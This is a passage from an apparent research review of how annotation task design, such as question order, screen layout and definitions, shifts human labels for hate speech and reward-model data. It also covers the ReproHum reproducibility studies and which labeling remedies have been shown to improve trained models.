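Only five of the eleven rows include a trained model, and in one of those, Bansal and colleagues trained their reward models on labels from GPT-3.5 rather than from people.

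### Points, agreement and accuracy

These rows can't be averaged into one typical effect because a shift in points, a change in agreement and a change in accuracy measure different things, and one can be large while another is zero.

Suppose annotators using an old screen label 30 of 100 tweets hateful. A new screen with a stronger warning leads them to add ten tweets and drop none. The share labeled hateful rises by 10 points, and Krippendorff's alpha between the old and new labels is about 0.8. If a screen with a new definition instead leads them to add ten tweets and drop ten others, the share stays the same, but alpha falls to about 0.5. The definition changed twice as many labels as the warning did, even though only the warning changed the share.

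Accuracy also depends on who labeled the test set. A classifier that reproduces the old labels perfectly would be 90% accurate against the labels collected with the warning screen and 80% accurate against those collected with the definition screen.

The accuracy figures for the five layouts are gaps between the best and the worst, and some gap would appear even if layout had no effect. Chance alone would separate the best and worst of five groups by about 2.3 standard deviations on average. If a classifier's balanced accuracy varied with a standard deviation of one percentage point when new annotators used the same layout, five such groups would typically show a gap of 2.3 points, the same as the gap for hate speech. Nobody has measured that standard deviation, but Eckman and colleagues present the result in their 2026 course as a gain of two percentage points from changing the instrument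 alone.

The gaps in label shares, 6.7 and 7.4 points, are also well above the 2 or 3 points that chance would typically produce between the highest and lowest of five groups.

### Asking about hate speech first

The closest thing to a replication in this literature is a pair of experiments by the same team. In 2022, annotators who got the hate speech question first labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech, compared with 39.3% for those who got it second. In 2023, the shares were 29.6% and 28.2%. The difference was in the same direction both times, but it shrank from 7.3 percentage points to 1.4.

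The two experiments started from different levels, so plain differences in points aren't quite comparable. Cohen's h adjusts for this:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

The formula stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 55% gives an h of 0.10, while a rise from 2% to 7%, which more than triples the number of flagged tweets, gives 0.25. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, as a rough guide for people with nothing better to go on. For the two experiments,

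$$h_{2022} = 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.466} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.393} \approx 1.50 - 1.36 \approx 0.15$$

$$h_{2023} = 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.296} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.282} \approx 1.15 - 1.12 = 0.03$$

Both effects are below Cohen's threshold for a small effect, and the later one is about a fifth the size of the earlier one. By comparison, the effect of the previous tweet in the 2022 experiment (33% versus 51%) has an h of 0.37.

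The standard error of h hardly depends on the percentages. It is roughly

$$\sqrt{\text{deff}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

where deff is the design effect, the correction for several labels coming from one person. If annotators account for 3% of the variation in labels, as they did in 2022, the 95% intervals run from 0.11 to 0.19 for the 2022 experiment and from −0.02 to 0.08 for the 2023 one. The difference between the two estimates is 3.7 standard errors, or 2.5 if annotators account for 10% of the variation. So the effect really was smaller with the new task and tweets, and it may have been zero. Someone who expected the original effect to reappear at its original size would have to call this a failed replication.

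In 2022, though, annotators who started with the offensive language question skipped the hate speech question if they answered "no". In 2023, everyone answered both questions, so only the order differed. The simplest explanation for the drop is that the skipped question, rather than the order, caused most of the 2022 gap. Results from the 2023 layouts where annotators answered one question for all 50 tweets before starting the other fit this explanation. Asking about hate speech first instead of second there raised the share of hate speech labels by 1.7 points (h = 0.04).

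The choice of tweets could also explain the drop. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) note that repeated experiments can differ because of the items or people sampled, as well as poor practice. The 2022 experiment sampled only 20 tweets, and the intervals above treat those tweets as fixed. Suppose question order has an average effect of 1.4 points, but the effect varies between tweets with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average effect over 20 random tweets would then have a standard error of 3.4 points, so a result of 7.3 would be only mildly surprising.

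An experiment with four conditions could separate these explanations. It would use both question orders, each with and without the skipped question, on the same few hundred tweets.

### One screen, opposite results

The effect of putting everything on one screen seems to have reversed. The single screen produced the highest share of offensive-language labels in 2022 (40.0%, compared with 35.4% and 33.8% for the split versions) but the lowest in 2023 (51.6%, compared with 54.4% to 59.0%).

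The most likely reason is that the answer options changed. Eckman and colleagues' slides show that in 2022 annotators were told to click the one category that best applied, so "offensive" meant offensive but not hateful. In 2023 they could tick both, so the two percentages measure different things.

This also explains why the single screen produced the most offensive language labels in 2022. In the split versions, annotators seem to have moved some tweets from offensive language to hate speech when the hate speech question came first, and to neither when the offensive language question came first.

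For the 2023 collection, Kern and colleagues dropped the older collection's rule that hate speech and offensive language exclude each other, because they found it too restrictive. An annotator who saw a box for each category could now label a tweet as both by ticking both boxes. But the tutorial still defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", which implied the old rule, and then gave an example of a tweet that contained both. Annotators who saw the two boxes together may have noticed the conflict and ticked only one, while those who answered a separate yes/no question about offensive language would have had less reason to think about it.

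Tweet selection can't produce the reversal by itself, since every layout within an experiment used the same tweets. It could still affect the size of the gaps, because a sample with many tweets that are both hateful and offensive would lose more "offensive" labels on a screen that allows only one answer. Chance is a poor explanation for most of the gaps, since those in 2022 and most of those in 2023 are more than four standard errors wide. The exception is the 2.8-point gap between the single screen and the layout that asked about hate speech for all the tweets first.

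Anyone could test the explanation with the published 2023 labels by removing the "offensive" label from every judgment that is also labeled "hate speech". If the single screen no longer comes last, the answer options caused the reversal.

### How independent the studies are

Research on annotation sensitivity draws on less data than the number of publications suggests. The five-layout paper, the analysis of position in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* and the human part of Reiter and colleagues' comparison with language models all use labels that 917 people gave in late 2022. Eckman and colleagues also describe PAIR, a simulation of what happens when some kinds of annotators are missing, which starts from apparently the same data, 3,000 tweets with 15 labels each for offensive language. These analyses address different questions, but if those 917 people were unusual in some way, all of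 the results would be affected.

Some teams have repeated their own results with new data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge paths by partial return in two games, and the share of matching choices rose by 22 percentage points in one and 26 in the other. This is the most consistent replication here, although each condition had only ten people.

Other teams have mostly tested different design features on different tasks, so their results support the general claim that task design changes labels but can't confirm the size of any particular effect. The main exception is that three teams have compared ratings with pairwise choices. The two formats agreed only slightly better than chance when different people used them, moderately when the same students used both at different times, and closely when Nvidia's annotators chose right after rating. Agreement seems to depend heavily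 on who answers and when, so none of the three results isolates the effect of format.

No outside team appears to have repeated any of the human experiments in the table with the same items and instrument. The five-layout experiment would be the easiest to repeat, because the paper includes the tutorial and diagrams of the layouts, and the labels and code are public.

Null results usually appear in papers with a more striking main finding. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference between asking whether an item violates a rule and asking whether it complies. *Bias in the Loop* found no clear effect of a bonus. Most such results can't rule out an effect of ordinary size. For example, Ross and colleagues' p-value implies that showing a definition could have changed the share of hate speech labels by anywhere from about -21 to +6 points. Nvidia's comparison of ratings and choices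 is more informative, because its RewardBench scores would be hard to reconcile with a difference of more than about two points. A search for null results will miss experiments that researchers never wrote up, so published effects are probably larger than typical ones.

### Images and other languages

Kern and colleagues studied only English tweets and annotators in the United States, and they warn that similar effects in surveys differ between cultures. They did not show that layout matters for images or video.

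Instrument effects also occur in image labeling. Balagopalan and colleagues found their largest gaps with pictures of meals and dogs. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on a more technical task, in which 120 people reviewed the boxes that a detector had drawn around objects in street scenes. Some used a standard interface, while others could see how uncertain the detector was about the boxes' positions. The second group produced better boxes. The result held when the analysis gave each participant a separate baseline, a precaution that several of the text experiments lack. The experiment provides evidence about the quality of the labels, but not about a detector trained on them.

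There is little evidence from languages other than English. Ross and colleagues randomly assigned German speakers to see a definition or not, but only 56 people took part. The Setswana and Estonian projects recorded how labels changed over time without assigning people to different versions of the task. None of these three projects trained a classifier on each version's labels.

### What happens when other labs repeat a task

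Researchers in a related field have tried direct repetition on a larger scale. They build systems that summarise or rewrite text, and they often pay people to judge the output, then rank the systems by the average judgment. The ReproHum project, coordinated by Anya Belz and colleagues, organised labs in several countries to repeat such evaluations with new people. The labs kept the design as close to the original as they could. Their results therefore suggest how much judgments change when different people do nearly the same task, a baseline that most annotation experiments lack.

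*QRA++* (2025), which sets out the project's measures, notes that repeated evaluations rarely produce the same scores, even when software computes them. The main measure is a coefficient of variation with a correction for small samples:

$$CV^* = 100\left(1+\frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{\bar{x}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times researchers have run the evaluation, $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the scores and $s^*$ is an unbiased estimate of their standard deviation. In one evaluation, people rated the readability of questions generated for children's stories from 1 to 5. One system averaged 4.71 originally and 3.85 in the repeat. Shifting the scale to start at 0 turns these scores into 3.71 and 2.85, which gives a CV* of 26.

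*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) classes values up to about 10 as good, 10 to about 30 as medium and anything higher as poor. Its table of 26 repeated evaluations contains 8 good, 13 medium and 5 poor results by those cut-offs.

Among the evaluations that replicated best was one in which people chose which of two generated texts was closer in meaning to an original. Two labs repeated it, and both ranked the four systems in the original order, with a CV* of 4. Among those that replicated worst was one in which two evaluators checked scientific definitions for factual errors. The original pair agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems contained errors. In the repeat, a pair of evaluators agreed on 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large difference between the systems disappeared.

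A medium score doesn't always undermine the conclusion. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had people rank three explanations of fact-checks for each of 40 claims. They found slight variation but supported the original conclusions, even though CV* across all the runs of that evaluation was 28. In the readability evaluation, all three systems scored lower the second time but kept their order, apparently only because the new raters were stricter. In a training set, stricter raters would lower the share of positive labels without changing which items rank highest.

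Belz and colleagues looked for features of the task that go with better reproducibility, and they name three that matter to designers of labeling tasks:

- **Few answer options.** They write that seven of the eight evaluations with a CV* below 11 had at most three options. Their table actually lists nine such evaluations, so it is seven of nine. But ten of the other 17 also had at most three options, which makes the pattern weak.
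- **Relative judgments.** Evaluations that compared outputs had an average CV* of 16, against 23 for those that rated each output directly. The difference is about one standard error. Comparisons also have a built-in advantage on this measure, because a strict panel can lower every rating but can't make every system lose.
- **More evaluators.** Of the 14 evaluations with seven or more evaluators, 13 had a CV* below 23. Small panels didn't always do badly, since three evaluations with only three evaluators each were among the good results.

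These are correlations across different tasks, and nobody assigned the features at random. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) came closer to an experiment on task design. It repeated an evaluation of how fluent generated text was, then collected more ratings with an altered definition of fluency and from the same people at different times. It concluded that the original evaluation had too few ratings and that the task's wording may have been quite ambiguous.

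### Missing documentation

ReproHum's original, more ambitious plan failed for lack of information. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team searched two leading publication venues for human evaluations from 2018 to 2022. After removing unsuitable and expensive studies, they had 116 papers. Fewer than 5% of these gave enough public information to repeat the evaluation. In 59 papers, even the number of participants was unclear.

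The team wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers and got replies for 39%. Many who replied couldn't help, most often because they had left a student position and nobody had kept the files. After several rounds of questions, the team had full details for experiments from only 15 papers, or 13%. They picked six experiments to repeat and found flaws, errors or bugs in five. The team never learned some details, such as whether the original researchers had shuffled the items.

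Belz and colleagues then decided instead to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary and have two labs run the same version. This makes the two new runs comparable, but a difference from the original results could come from the corrections.

Labeling projects have the same problem. Kern and colleagues suggest that poor documentation may explain why researchers struggled to recreate the labeling process behind ImageNet, a famous collection of labeled pictures. Their own paper has a small gap of this kind, because it describes the 2022 experiment as splitting the task over two screens but omits that the second question depended on the first answer. Someone who read only that paper would think the two experiments were nearly identical and would find the shrinking order effect much more puzzling than it is.

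### Whether the remedies improve models

Some specific changes to labeling tasks have improved models. Balagopalan and colleagues got more accurate classifiers by asking labelers whether a rule was broken, and Nvidia's reward model improved when it used how strongly people preferred one response over another. There is much less evidence that following the general advice for labeling projects improves models.

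Beck, and Eckman and colleagues, recommend randomising the order of items, which Mathur and colleagues did. But no study seems to have compared a model trained on labels from shuffled items with one trained on labels from a fixed order. Shuffling takes almost no effort when the items don't need their context, so developers have little reason to wait for such a study.

Pretesting takes more work. Beck suggests asking a few annotators to explain every label before the main data collection, much as survey researchers have people think aloud while answering a draft questionnaire. He cites research in which asking for reasons improved the labels, although experienced crowdworkers were less likely to give reasons when this was optional.

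The problems a pretest can find depend on how researchers use it. Schroeder and colleagues ran one and used the excerpts and labels with the highest agreement as comprehension checks. Such checks catch people who aren't reading, but they can't reveal that two careful annotators understand a difficult label differently, because selecting for high agreement removes those cases. No study appears to have compared a model trained on labels from a pretested instrument with one trained on labels from its first draft.

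Documenting the instrument lets other people repeat the work and find out why two sets of labels differ, which ReproHum mostly couldn't do. Documentation can't improve a model directly.

Of these four remedies, only mixing several versions of the task has been tested directly on trained models. It helped on some kinds of text in Pyatkin and colleagues' study, though perhaps partly because it added labels. There is also a statistical argument for mixing. The share of hate speech labels varied across the five layouts with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so a developer who picks one layout at random risks an error of about that size relative to the average of all reasonable layouts. Using five such layouts equally would cut that error to about 1.2 points, but it would not remove a bias common to all of them.

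Kern and colleagues recommend mixing layouts but didn't train a classifier on mixed labels. Their data would allow it, because each tweet has 15 labels, three from each layout. Researchers could draw three of the 15 at random for each tweet and train on the same number of labels as before. The fairest comparison with the single-layout classifiers would use ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, because a test set that combines all five layouts would favor a cut-off learned from the mixture.
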